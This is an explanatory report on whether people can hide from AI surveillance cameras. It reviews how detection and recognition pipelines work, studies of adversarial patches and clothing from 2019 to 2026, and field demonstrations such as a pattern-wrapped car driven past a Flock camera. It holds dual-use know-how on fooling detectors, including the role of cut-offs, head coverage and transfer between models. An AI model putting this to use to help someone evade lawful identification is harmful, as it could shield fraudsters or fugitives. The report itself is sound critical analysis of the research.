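# Hiding from AI cameras: does the long-run advantage lie with evaders or detectors?

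## What must a camera system do to find a person, and what counts as hiding from it?

Hiding from AI cameras means changing how one looks or moves so that software analysing a camera feed fails to detect a person or to identify them. People have tried make-up, masks, wigs, printed clothing and unusual ways of walking. Some want privacy, some want to commit fraud, and many are researchers who attack the software to find its weak spots. The companies and police forces that run these systems respond by retraining models, adding sensors and recognising people by several traits at once. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of one billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2021.

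In this report, the *hider* is the person who hides, and the *seeker* is whoever builds or runs the camera system. Which of them gains over the long run, as models improve and footage accumulates, depends partly on what counts as hiding. A camera system is a sequence of separate programs, often with a human at the end, and a trick that defeats one step may not affect the next.

### From the camera to the officer

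British police forces look for wanted people with live facial recognition, which uses cameras to compare passing faces with a watchlist. *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's professional guidance for forces, describes a system that captures an image, detects a face, extracts its features and compares them with the watchlist.

To recognise a face, a system first needs a good enough picture, typically one with 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, according to a policy from Devon & Cornwall Police in south-west England, *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). A typical two-megapixel camera can capture that much detail for at most three or four people side by side, and it usually has to be mounted much lower than existing CCTV to capture faces from the front. Someone who is too far away, or behind a taller person, avoids face recognition without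 trying.

Next, a detector draws boxes on the frames. A *person detector* boxes whole bodies and a face detector boxes faces, but neither identifies anybody. Each box carries a confidence score, and the system discards boxes below a cut-off that the seeker chooses. Some systems use two detectors. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system built to identify people from drones or from up to a kilometre away, for a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its main detector occasionally boxed traffic cones, so the designers added a second and kept only the boxes that both confirmed. This rule removes false boxes but can't recover a person whom the main detector missed.

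A *tracker* then links the boxes from frame to frame into one path per person. FarSight's tracker builds on ByteTrack, a method that links the high-confidence boxes first and then the low-confidence ones. This matters to a hider because if a patterned shirt only lowers the detector's confidence for a second or two, the system may still keep track of the person wearing it. Liu and colleagues also store small patches of each person's appearance so that the software can reconnect the path of anyone who leaves the scene and returns.

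The *recogniser* turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to make similar for two pictures of one person and different for two people. A common way to compare templates *a* and *b* is cosine similarity,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A score above the seeker's threshold counts as a possible match. FarSight makes separate templates for face, gait (the way a person walks) and body shape, and it weights the scores by how well the camera captured each trait. Against a system of this kind, covering the face removes one input out of three.

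Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory found that, at the settings London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, the algorithm had an 89% chance of flagging a person on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it wrongly flagged at most one passer-by in 6,000. So about one listed person in nine goes unflagged without any disguise, and a disguise helps only if it raises that share.

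Finally, when a score clears the threshold, officers compare the two pictures and decide whether they match and whether to approach the person. London's police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and got ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Officers judged all ten to be wrong. This review protects passers-by whom the software wrongly flags, but it covers only alerts. A wanted man whom the software misses will get past unless an officer standing by the van happens to notice him.

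Someone who evades a live camera system may also be found later in its recorded footage. Devon & Cornwall Police immediately delete the template of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, but they may keep the video for up to 31 days, or longer if an investigation needs it. A template works only with the algorithm that produced it, but a new algorithm can make new templates from old images. British police already search recorded footage after a crime.

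### Three ways to hide

The most complete form of hiding is *not being detected*. The software draws no box, and the later stages have nothing to work on.

*Not being recognised* is a more modest goal, in which the system registers a person but fails to match them to the right record. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call this dodging. Person recognition also includes deciding whether two sightings show the same person, so a seeker may still be able to follow an unnamed figure in a red coat from one camera to another and learn the name later from a single good frame.

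*Being taken for someone else*, or impersonation, is a different aim. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, contrast a person who wants to enter a casino unrecognised with a fraudster who wants to get into somebody else's bank account. The person at the casino has the easier task. With 10,000 people on file, that person succeeds if the system returns any of 9,999 wrong names or no match at all, whereas the fraudster needs one particular wrong name. NIST (2025), the US standards institute where Ngan and colleagues work, reports that the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim unemployment benefits in the second half of 2020. Some used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

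These goals call for different designs, and success at one is no evidence of success at another. A shirt that stops a person detector from drawing a box around the body may leave the face visible to a separate face detector. A full mask hides the face, but a person detector can still detect the wearer.

### Why a pattern can fool a model and not a person

A modern person detector is a neural network that learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules about heads and legs. Engineers give it many images in which people have already marked the correct boxes, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes match the marked ones. The network can use any pixel pattern that helps, including patterns that mean nothing to the human eye. NIST gives reliance on such "non-robust features" as a possible explanation for the errors, which is plausible but not settled.

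The textbook case is digital. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the answer that a model with internal numbers $\theta$ gives for image $x$, and $y$ for the correct answer. An adversarial example adds a change $\sigma$ such that

$$h_\theta(x+\sigma)\neq y \quad\text{while}\quad \|\sigma\|_p<\eta,$$

where $\eta$ caps the size of the change. An attacker who has the model can calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change pushes the answer towards error, and can then nudge all the pixels together. Each nudge may be too small to see. Thousands of them in concert can flip the output.

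Printing and photographing a picture erases changes that fine. According to Nguyen and colleagues, physical attackers therefore stop trying to make the changes invisible and search for a bold *adversarial pattern* that still works after simulated changes in light, distance, angle and blur. A *patch* covers a small area, and adversarial clothing covers most of the body. A human onlooker sees a person in a loud shirt, because the head, arms and legs are still visible. The detector's score can still fall, because it depends on whatever features its training happened to reward.

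A face detector can also find a face in an image that no person would call a face. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, constructed such images for a widely used detector, which still labelled some of them as faces after the researchers had printed and photographed them.

### How to count a success

Published tests mostly report two numbers. *Attack success rate* is the share of test images in which the detector fails to find the person. *Average precision* (AP) is a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and correctly the detector finds people, so a lower score means better hiding.

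In this example, ten images each show one person in a patterned shirt. The detector draws five boxes in total, listed here from highest to lowest confidence.

| Confidence | Is it a person? | Correct boxes so far ÷ all boxes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.6 | no, a lamp post | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.3 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |

If the seeker accepts every box above 0.25, the detector finds four people and misses six, so the attack success rate is 60%. If the cut-off rises to 0.7, the detector finds only two people, and the success rate for the same shirt rises to 80%. AP doesn't depend on a single cut-off because it uses the whole list. In its simplest version, it is the sum of the right-hand column for the correct boxes, divided by the number of people: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.355, or an AP of 35.5. (Benchmarks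 use slightly different averaging rules.) Both the success rate and AP need to be compared with results for plain clothes, because if the detector misses one of the ten people in an ordinary shirt, the pattern didn't cause that miss.

Neither number measures the chance of walking past a camera undetected, which can be much lower than the success rate on a single image. FarSight processes seven frames a second, so a ten-second crossing gives it seventy chances to detect the person. If a pattern worked in 99% of frames and every frame were an independent draw, the chance of escaping detection in all seventy would be $0.99^{70}$, about 49%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, which improves the hider's odds, and a single detection gives the system little to build a track from.

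Police measure recognisers by their *true recognition rate*. If ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and nine trigger a correct alert, the rate is 90%. Devon & Cornwall Police note that a force can measure this only by planting known people, such as its own officers, in the crowd. A real fugitive whom the system misses triggers no alert, so it is very hard to know how often people hide successfully in practice.

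### What the hider knows about the system

Results also depend on how much the attacker knew. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test of the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings but may be able to submit images and read the answers. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 of these queries to fool a classifier.

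A pedestrian usually can't get even the confidence scores from a police van's camera. The hider must then rely on *transfer*, which means computing a pattern against another model and hoping it also works on the one behind the camera. It sometimes does, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries between "person" and "not a person". Transfer results are therefore usually the most relevant for hiding in public, and a white-box figure is better read as the hider's best case.

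An *adaptive* attack is one that the attacker computes against the system with its defence in place. Seekers need this test as much as hiders do, because a defence that stops earlier patterns may fail once somebody designs a pattern to beat it. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks later broke.

### CV Dazzle, and what winning would mean

The best-known early attempt used make-up and hairstyles rather than a printed pattern. In *CV Dazzle*, the artist Harvey describes a 2010 master's thesis at New York University that used them against Viola-Jones, then the standard face detector ("CV" stands for computer vision, and "dazzle" was a First World War ship camouflage). Viola-Jones puts an image through some 20 to 25 stages of tests for the light and dark areas that faces usually have, and the make-up disrupted that arrangement. Harvey reports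 that five looks, each tried against four versions of the detector, blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photographs had roughly the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the outcome. The designs were not meant to hide the wearer from people, and bold geometric make-up, if anything, attracts attention.

Security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised against using the original looks since 2016. *HyperFace*, his follow-up, was a textile covered in false faces, meant to draw the same old detector away from the real one. It never went on sale because its value as camouflage was temporary and had passed. Meanwhile, in 2013, researchers had found how to directly compute image changes that cause neural networks to make errors. By 2016 they had applied the method to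 printed pictures and spectacle frames, and adversarial patches and clothing aimed at person detectors followed from about 2019.

CV Dazzle did well on two measures and badly on a third. It brought the *miss rate*, the share of people whom the system fails to find, close to 100% against its chosen detector. Its *cost per success* was low because make-up is cheap. (The *offence-defence balance* is how much one side must spend to offset a given effort by the other.) But it did not offer *protection that lasts*, since the looks were obsolete within three to six years. A seeker can also do well on one measure and badly on another. A force might halve its miss rate but pay so much for each additional person found that it can afford the system in only a few places. Protection can also fail retroactively: a hider who beats the live software every day for a month can still be found in all of that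 month's footage if somebody runs a better model over the stored video once.

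## How well do printed patterns hide people from detectors in published tests?

In the strongest filmed tests of 2025, patterned clothes hid their wearers in at least 80% of video frames when researchers had designed the pattern on a copy of the detector they were testing. Against other detectors, the clothes hid their wearers in 34% to 100% of frames. Staying hidden for a whole clip is harder. In a study that measured this, the clothes worked from start to finish in about two-fifths of three-second clips.

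### What the researchers compute

An attack turns the training of a detector around. The researchers leave the detector's internal numbers alone and adjust the picture, or at least the part of it that they will later print. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, write the goal in a form that, slightly simplified, fits nearly all of this work:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\eta,\tau,b}\Big[\,c\big(x(p,\theta,\eta,\tau,b)\big)\Big]$$

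Here $p$ is the pattern, and each simulated image $x$ shows a person wearing it in a pose $\theta$, with the camera at position $\eta$, under light $\tau$ and against a background $b$. The detector's confidence in the box that best fits that person is $c$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random draws of pose, camera position, light and background, and "min" means the computer searches for the pattern with the lowest average confidence.

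Averaging the detector's confidence over different views makes a pattern usable outside the computer. Suppose one pattern lowers the confidence to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.90 from the side, while another lowers it to 0.30 from both. The averages are 0.475 and 0.30, so the search selects the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the second hides its wearer from both directions.

Papers differ in what they count as hidden. Most compare the detector's box with the true one by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Under a common rule, the hider succeeds if no confident "person" box reaches an IoU of 0.5. A confident box around the wearer's shins therefore counts as a success for the hider, although a guard watching the screen would see a box on a person. Li and colleagues argue that this rule overstates how well attacks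 work, and some of the results below support their argument.

### From cardboard to clothing, 2019 to 2023

The early work is now dated, both in its methods and in the detectors it attacked. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) pasted patches onto pedestrians in test photographs and counted how many people were still found by YOLOv2, a 2017 member of the YOLO family of fast detectors. The detector found 87% of people with a patch of random noise and 26% with the best computed patch, which lowered its score for the presence of any object. Lowering only the score for "person" worked much worse (78% still found), and the detector tended to relabel the person as something else.

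Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. It seemed to work when held in the right place, but the researchers did not measure a success rate. Their patches worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a 2016 detector with a different design from the one they targeted.

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed the cardboard design on a T-shirt, and it succeeded only 18% of the time. Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles, so they filmed someone in a checkerboard T-shirt, measured how the wrinkles shifted the corners of the squares, and added those distortions to the average. The resulting shirt succeeded 57% of the time on film against YOLOv2, compared with 74% in simulation.

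A printed patch can fail when seen from the side, because the camera sees only part of it. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating texture so that any piece would work by itself, and had a tailor make clothes from it. Three people then turned slowly on the spot 2 m from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Against the YOLOv2 detector, averaged over nine confidence cut-offs, the dress hid its wearer 89% of the time, the T-shirt 77% and the skirt 29%, compared with 9% for cloth with random colours. The clothes worked best from the front and back. They were less effective from the side, where the camera sees less cloth, and at greater distances.

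The same experiment shows that a patch can work in edited photographs but fail on real clothes. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's average precision (AP) from 100 to 35 in the photographs, but AP was still 99.5 when people wore the patch on their clothes and turned around in front of a real camera.

A texture of this kind attracts human attention. In 2023 some of the same researchers published an alternative, called AdvCaT or AdvCamou in other papers, that looks like ordinary camouflage clothing. They computed the pattern on a static 3D model of a body. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the design and tested it in simulation on the detector it targeted, it succeeded 97% of the time on a person in a fixed pose and about 26% of the time when the pose varied.

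### Clothes that allow for movement

To handle changes in pose, Li and colleagues used a short video to build a 3D model of a person that they could move into new poses, including ones the person never took on camera. They then searched for a pattern that worked across all of them. Their target was an old R-CNN detector (the paper names both Fast R-CNN, from 2015, and its successor, Faster R-CNN). The headline success rate of 92.7% comes from simulated people in new poses. It is still 86% under a much stricter rule, which counts the person as found if a confident box has an IoU of at least 0.1.

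The physical test used models built from film of five people, and the patterns were printed on long-sleeved tops and trousers. Recordings at 1 to 5 m in six settings, from a classroom to outdoors at 6 p.m., gave success rates of 92 to 98% against the detector used in the design. In one-minute phone videos of a hallway, a lawn and a library, the rate was 80 to 84%. The same clothes reached 78% against Mask R-CNN, which is closely related to the target detector, and 65% against Deformable DETR, which has a different architecture. They did worse against SSD, another old detector. All of these results use the lenient 0.5 rule.

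In the study's main simulated comparison, which held the pose fixed, the pattern worked about half the time against YOLOv8 (2023), the only recent YOLO model in the study. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 worked 59% of the time against YOLOv8 but only 23% of the time against the R-CNN detector. Patterns seem to transfer best within a family of detectors, so it helps a hider to know even roughly what kind of model the camera uses. Covering more of the body also helped a great deal. Simulated success against the R-CNN detector rose from 23% with the pattern on the torso alone to 84% with the arms and thighs covered too.

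Someone who is hidden in 85% of frames is still detected in about one frame out of seven, and a tracker can use those frames. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent these detections in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They simulated a whole walk, including how the cloth swings and folds, and gave the most weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, so that the search for a pattern concentrated on the frames most likely to reveal the wearer. They designed a shirt, trousers and a hat to evade YOLOv3, a 2018 detector.

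In the physical test, the camera was 2.5 to 3 m up and looked steeply down at someone who started 3 m away. The researchers filmed 48 clips of about three seconds each, covering twelve directions, indoors and outdoors. They don't report the number of wearers. The clothes hid the person in 86% of frames, by a stricter standard than most studies use (a confidence cut-off of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1). In 39.6% of clips (19 of 48), they hid the person in every frame.

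If each of the 180 frames in a clip were an independent draw with an 86.2% chance of success, the chance of getting through all of them would be about one in 400 billion. Some clips did hide the person throughout, so failures must bunch together, with some walks exposing the person again and again. This bunching helps the hider. But in the other 29 clips the detector found the person at least once within three seconds, and most people spend longer than that in front of a camera.

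Zhou and colleagues also tested their method with individual parts removed. Without the extra weight on bad frames, the per-frame rate on film fell from 86% to 71%, and the share of clips in which the person stayed hidden throughout fell from 40% to 4%. Without the hat, the per-frame rate was 62%. They suspect that the head is one of the main cues detectors use to find people. Without realistic cloth in the simulation, the per-frame rate was 57%, and the person stayed hidden throughout in just one clip in 48.

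The clothes worked unusually well against detectors that the researchers had not used to design them. In filmed tests, they reached 84% against YOLOv8, 81% against YOLOX (2021), 70% against SSD and 63% against Deformable DETR.

The steep camera angle may account for some of the hiding, and the results include no figure for ordinary clothes. In the simulated tests, all four rival patterns did better as the camera rose, with the weakest going from 7% at an elevation of 40° to 53% at 70°. The most likely explanation is that YOLOv3 misses many people from above whatever they wear. The 86% figure therefore probably overstates the pattern's own effect, and only filming someone walking in a plain shirt could show by how much.

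### Do newer detectors do better?

Most of the detectors covered so far are old. Faster R-CNN, SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 date from 2016 to 2018, and someone installing a system now is more likely to choose a newer model such as YOLOv8. *AdvReal* (2025), from a group led by Beihang University in Beijing, covers detectors from the widest range of years. The researchers combined photographs of real pedestrians with 3D renderings of clothed bodies, designed a patch using only YOLOv2, and tested it in simulation on seven other detectors. The last column gives the share of people each detector misses with a plain grey patch, as a baseline.

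| Detector | Year | Success, computed patch | Success, grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known to the attacker) | 2017 | 89% | 0.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2016 | 51% | 0.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | 78% | 0.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | 74% | 4% |
| Deformable DETR | 2021 | 59% | 7% |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | 67% | 5% |
| YOLOv11 | 2024 | 68% | 6% |
| YOLOv12 | 2025 | 70% | 4% |

The paper's abstract describes the 70% against YOLOv12 as a physical result, but it comes from these digital tests. The patterns hide people less well from an unknown detector than from a known one, but the unknown detector's age makes little difference. YOLOv12 did no better than YOLOv8, and the oldest model in the table held up best. However, the newer YOLO models were small versions that used less than a twentieth of the computation of Faster R-CNN, and the researchers note that more complex models tend to be more robust.

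The measured success rate depends heavily on the IoU threshold. A patch that the researchers computed on Faster R-CNN itself succeeded 99.6% of the time under the usual 0.5 rule, which they describe as nearly complete suppression of the detector's output. The success rate fell to 44% at an IoU of 0.3 and to 7% at 0.1. The detector therefore still drew a confident "person" box on or near the wearer in 93% of images, but the box was the wrong size or in the wrong place. Such errors could hurt a self-driving car, the application the researchers had in mind, because it has to know exactly where a pedestrian is, but an intruder would still set off an alarm.

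With that reservation, the clothes also did well when filmed. The Beihang group printed six patches on a top and eight on trousers and tested them against YOLOv5 at 2, 3 and 4 m. Each percentage is based on about 37 images, and the paper doesn't state how many people wore the clothes. Clothes designed using YOLOv5 succeeded at least 84% of the time at every distance, in both good and poor light. Clothes designed using Faster R-CNN, a different kind of detector, did just as well (92 to 100%). Clothes designed using YOLOv2 succeeded 81%, 93% and 97% of the time at the three distances in good light. In poor light, they succeeded 94% of the time at 2 m and 3 m, but only 34% at 4 m. In separate videos, the wearers turned in a full circle, and success dropped when they stood sideways, with less of the pattern and relatively more of the face, hands and feet in view.

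Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also study transfer in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, and call their method TriPatch. A detector first produces many overlapping boxes for each person, and a clean-up step then keeps the most confident one and deletes its neighbours. Earlier attacks mostly targeted the confidence score, and the researchers argue that the other parts of the detector can partly compensate for such an attack. Their patch targets the confidence score, the placement of the boxes and the clean-up step together.

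In one paper, researchers computed patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN to YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tried each patch on all eight. They used a standard set of pedestrian photographs, with average precision (AP) without a patch defined as 100. Every patch reduced AP to 45 or lower on every detector. The heading and text of the results table are inconsistent about which axis shows the detector under attack. The text's version fits the rest of the paper better. If it is right, patches computed on other models cut YOLOv8's AP to between 12 and 21, and YOLOv9's to between 15 and 26.

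The same paper also tested the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, which lowered YOLOv9's AP to 16, compared with 7 for TriPatch. Five years of detector development had not removed the weakness that the first cardboard patch exploited, at least for an attacker who can edit the photographs.

The physical evidence for TriPatch is much more limited. Volunteers wore a 24 cm patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, either facing it or turned 30° to one side, with 20 trials for each combination. The researchers report high success, with the best results when volunteers faced the camera and when they were 1 to 1.5 m away. They describe 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, but a camera on a lamp post is farther than that from everyone who walks under it.

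Patterns designed to look ordinary still tend to be less effective at hiding people. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make patches that resemble normal pictures, and lets the subject change during the search, for example from a dog to a bird, when that lowers the detector's score. When 45 people each picked the four most natural patches from a mixed set, 34 included the best *Diff-NAT* patch. In edited photographs, the patches cut AP to between 4 and 32 on the detectors they targeted. But none of those detectors is newer than 2020, and a patch computed on YOLOv2 left YOLOv3's AP at 51. The physical evidence consists of example photographs of people with 40 cm panels. In the Beihang group's simulations, two earlier natural-looking designs did worst of all the computed patterns against YOLOv2, with success rates of 6% and zero. As of 2026, most of the evidence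 that clothing can both fool a current detector and pass for normal comes from Zhou and colleagues, who started from photographs of real garments with busy prints.

### The same pattern in different laboratories

Several of these papers test each other's designs, and the results vary widely. In simulations against YOLOv3 with the same IoU of 0.1, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 8% for the repeating texture of Hu and colleagues, while Zhou and colleagues measured 81%. Camera height probably explains part of the gap, since Li and colleagues simulated cameras from level to 30° above the person and Zhou and colleagues used 40° to 70°. Each team also had to rebuild a competitor's pattern and had little reason to make it work as well as possible. A 60-point lead for a new design over an old one is therefore weak evidence of how well either would work elsewhere.

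Stronger evidence comes from a filmed test by a rival, the Beihang group, which made clothes with Hu and colleagues' texture and tried them against YOLOv5, a newer detector. The clothes hid the wearer 97% of the time at 2 m, the distance at which Hu and colleagues had filmed, but 82% at 3 m and 21% at 4 m.

Together, these experiments show that printed cloth can hide a moving person from a detector, from most sides, and sometimes from a detector that the designer had no access to. But we can't infer from them how often this would work on the street, because the wearers cooperated and the researchers chose the place, the light and the distance, which never exceeded 5 m in the tests that report it. The tests also used ordinary colour video without heat sensors, and the detectors were research models run on the recordings, not commercial surveillance products.

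The samples of people are also very small, even when researchers extract many frames from each video. A pattern that fails for 45% of the population would still have a 5% chance of working for all five people in a random sample. Success varies between wearers. When Li and colleagues computed a pattern for one simulated person and put it on another, success fell by 20 to 35%, which they attributed to differences in body shape and movement.

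## Do these patterns work on the street, against cameras in use?

Public evidence from cameras in use is thin. In the best-known field test, from August 2026, a number-plate camera missed a patterned car, but only after the testers had covered the windows as well as the bodywork. A journalist who tried patterned clothes from several brands walked past a home security camera without setting it off, but the same clothes failed against software that looks for body poses. Neither test produced a success rate. The reports also include no comparison with a plain wrap or plain clothes of the same cut, so it is hard to tell how much the patterns themselves helped.

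### noRecognition: 31 million digital tests

The car test came from noRecognition, a project that the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen runs from his home in Kansas City. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he has worked on it for about a year, partly because he felt uneasy that cameras could track people at a protest he attended. He began by attacking open-source detectors one at a time, then built a model that makes the patterns itself and improves by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error guided by a reward). The model tests each pattern by running detection software on an object covered in it. If the software still identifies the object, the model changes the pattern and tries again. It now produces new patterns every minute.

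Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests. That equals roughly one per second for a year, so nearly all of them must have taken place in software. The tests are steps in a search, and the model discards most of the patterns it tries. Their number therefore shows how extensively the project has searched, but doesn't measure how well the chosen patterns work. Such a large search also creates a risk that the best pattern scored well partly by luck on the pictures used to choose it, which only tests on new pictures of new people can reveal.

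According to Swearingen, the model has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. The algorithms include software used in systems associated with Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, Axon's police body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project's research, lists the 11 as five person detectors, four face detectors and two programs that compare faces. A patterned shirt most directly attacks the person detectors, which make up fewer than half of the 11. It is unclear whether any single pattern beats all 11.

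A pattern said to "defeat" a detector can still fail some of the time. The blog post reports that, in digital tests, clothes covering the whole body hid the person from a public version of YOLOv5 90% of the time. Against a detector that the project had extracted from a commercial surveillance camera's software, they succeeded in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The post is a second-hand source and should carry limited weight, but if it is right, the second figure is more useful because it comes from a model that a manufacturer installed.

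Price, a supporter of the project, previewed a talk by Swearingen in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* and wrote that he tests against "the same model architectures" that run inside Clearview AI, Axon and Palantir products. An architecture is only the layout of a network. Each company trains it on its own images and ends up with different internal numbers. The extracted detector seems to be an example. The post labels it as a form of YOLOv5, yet the hider did almost 30 percentage points worse against it than against the public version, in tests done before anything was printed.

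Outsiders have little information with which to check these results. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that the project's published material reveals little about how or why the patterns work. The website displays some examples, but Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train their models on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. This makes independent testing harder, because the failure of a pattern from the website reveals little about whether the stronger ones work.

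The project also has something to sell. By the end of August 2026, a crowdfunding campaign for its clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

### The wrapped Toyota

Swearingen first tested the project publicly on 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. In the first reports, Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective," and the security company Bitdefender wrote that the camera had filmed the car but its detection software had logged nothing.

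Donut Media's video, released a few weeks later, complicates this account. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen explained that the camera takes and saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score below that. The camera still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team then wrapped the windows too, which blocked the driver's view, and the camera failed to trigger. Carscoops concludes that the team "barely" beat the camera.

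Still, a commercial camera failed to register a car in plain view, even though the attacker didn't write its software and probably couldn't inspect all of it. This suggests that at least one product shares the weakness that laboratories found in research models.

But this test was easier than hiding a person would be, partly because a car is rigid, so the pattern doesn't fold or swing as it does on cloth. The 75% cut-off also favours the hider. In the filmed clothing test by Zhou and colleagues, any box with a confidence above 30% counted as a detection, so a score of 60% would have counted there but not in Las Vegas. Confidence scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. If Swearingen is right about the cut-off, Flock could make the same wrap less effective by lowering it, but would then save more pictures of things that aren't cars.

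Carscoops doesn't give the number of passes, and a single miss is weak evidence that the pattern worked unless the camera reliably detects ordinary cars. These cameras make many mistakes even when no pattern is used. Jalopnik reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. But reading a plate is harder than detecting a car, so the two failure rates could be very different.

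### Why a test needs a plain garment

Wrapping the windows added more of the pattern, but it also hid the glass, one of the features that make a car recognizable. Plain grey vinyl would have hidden the glass just as well. Carscoops doesn't describe a test with a plain wrap, so we can't tell from the video whether the camera stopped detecting the car because of the pattern or because the windows were covered.

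Clothing raises the same problem, because a long, loose garment hides the waist and part of the outline of the arms and legs, and a detector may miss the wearer whatever is printed on it. Researchers can separate the two effects with a *control garment*, which has the same cut and coverage but lacks the computed pattern. The same person wears each in turn on the same route, and only the difference between the two results is evidence that the pattern works.

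noRecognition does this in its simulations, according to hamradio.my, with a solid black garment as the control. In the post's worked example, the person in black goes undetected 10% of the time and the person in the pattern 65%, so the pattern gets credit for 55 percentage points. The post doesn't give the black garment's score for the test that produced the 61.7%. The pattern's own contribution there could be anything up to 61.7 points.

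The result also depends on what the control garment looks like. Black clothes may blend into the background at dusk, which would help the control evade detection and make the pattern look less effective than it is. They may also stand out against a pale wall, which would make the pattern look more effective than it is. A garment in random bright colours is a more demanding comparison than a plain one, because it tests whether any bright print would have worked as well. Hu and colleagues made this comparison in their laboratory tests.

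A shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert shows what a demonstration without a control can establish. Weckert designed it in response to the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition, which the police recently installed outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. Many cameras of this type can also flag people who are lying down, fighting or loitering, and Weckert worries that their alerts will bring the police to homeless people.

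In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter describes trying the shirt in front of a demonstration camera. The camera's software first drew a green box around him with the label "PERSON". Weckert then handed him the shirt, which has blurry, flowery blobs of green and pink. The box vanished when the reporter held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he pulled it away, and vanished again when he put it back.

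The box disappeared and reappeared as the reporter raised and lowered the shirt, so the shirt almost certainly caused the change, but the print on it may not have. Holding up any shirt covers much of the body, and the obvious comparison would be a plain white one held the same way. The reporter also held the shirt rather than wearing it, and Xu and colleagues found that a design made for flat cardboard mostly failed on a wrinkled T-shirt. The demonstration camera was also not one of the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, which may run a different model with different settings.

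### Twenty-five frames in a row

A camera gets many chances to detect someone who crosses a street. If each frame were an independent draw, a pattern that works in 96% of frames would get through 25 in a row with a probability of

$$0.96^{25}\approx 0.36,$$

or about 36%. For one that works in 65% of frames, it is $0.65^{25}$, or about 2 in 100,000. The first pattern fails in one frame in 25 and the second in about one in three, which sounds like a moderate difference, but over a short walk it separates a fair chance from practically none.

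Twenty-five frames is a realistic number, and FarSight would process that many in under four seconds. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "cars"*, quotes an analysis of a Flock camera that hackers had captured. The camera can produce dozens of images of a single passing vehicle, and its logs listed more than a million images over several weeks. Its software also detects people and bicycles, so a number-plate camera may capture pedestrians too.

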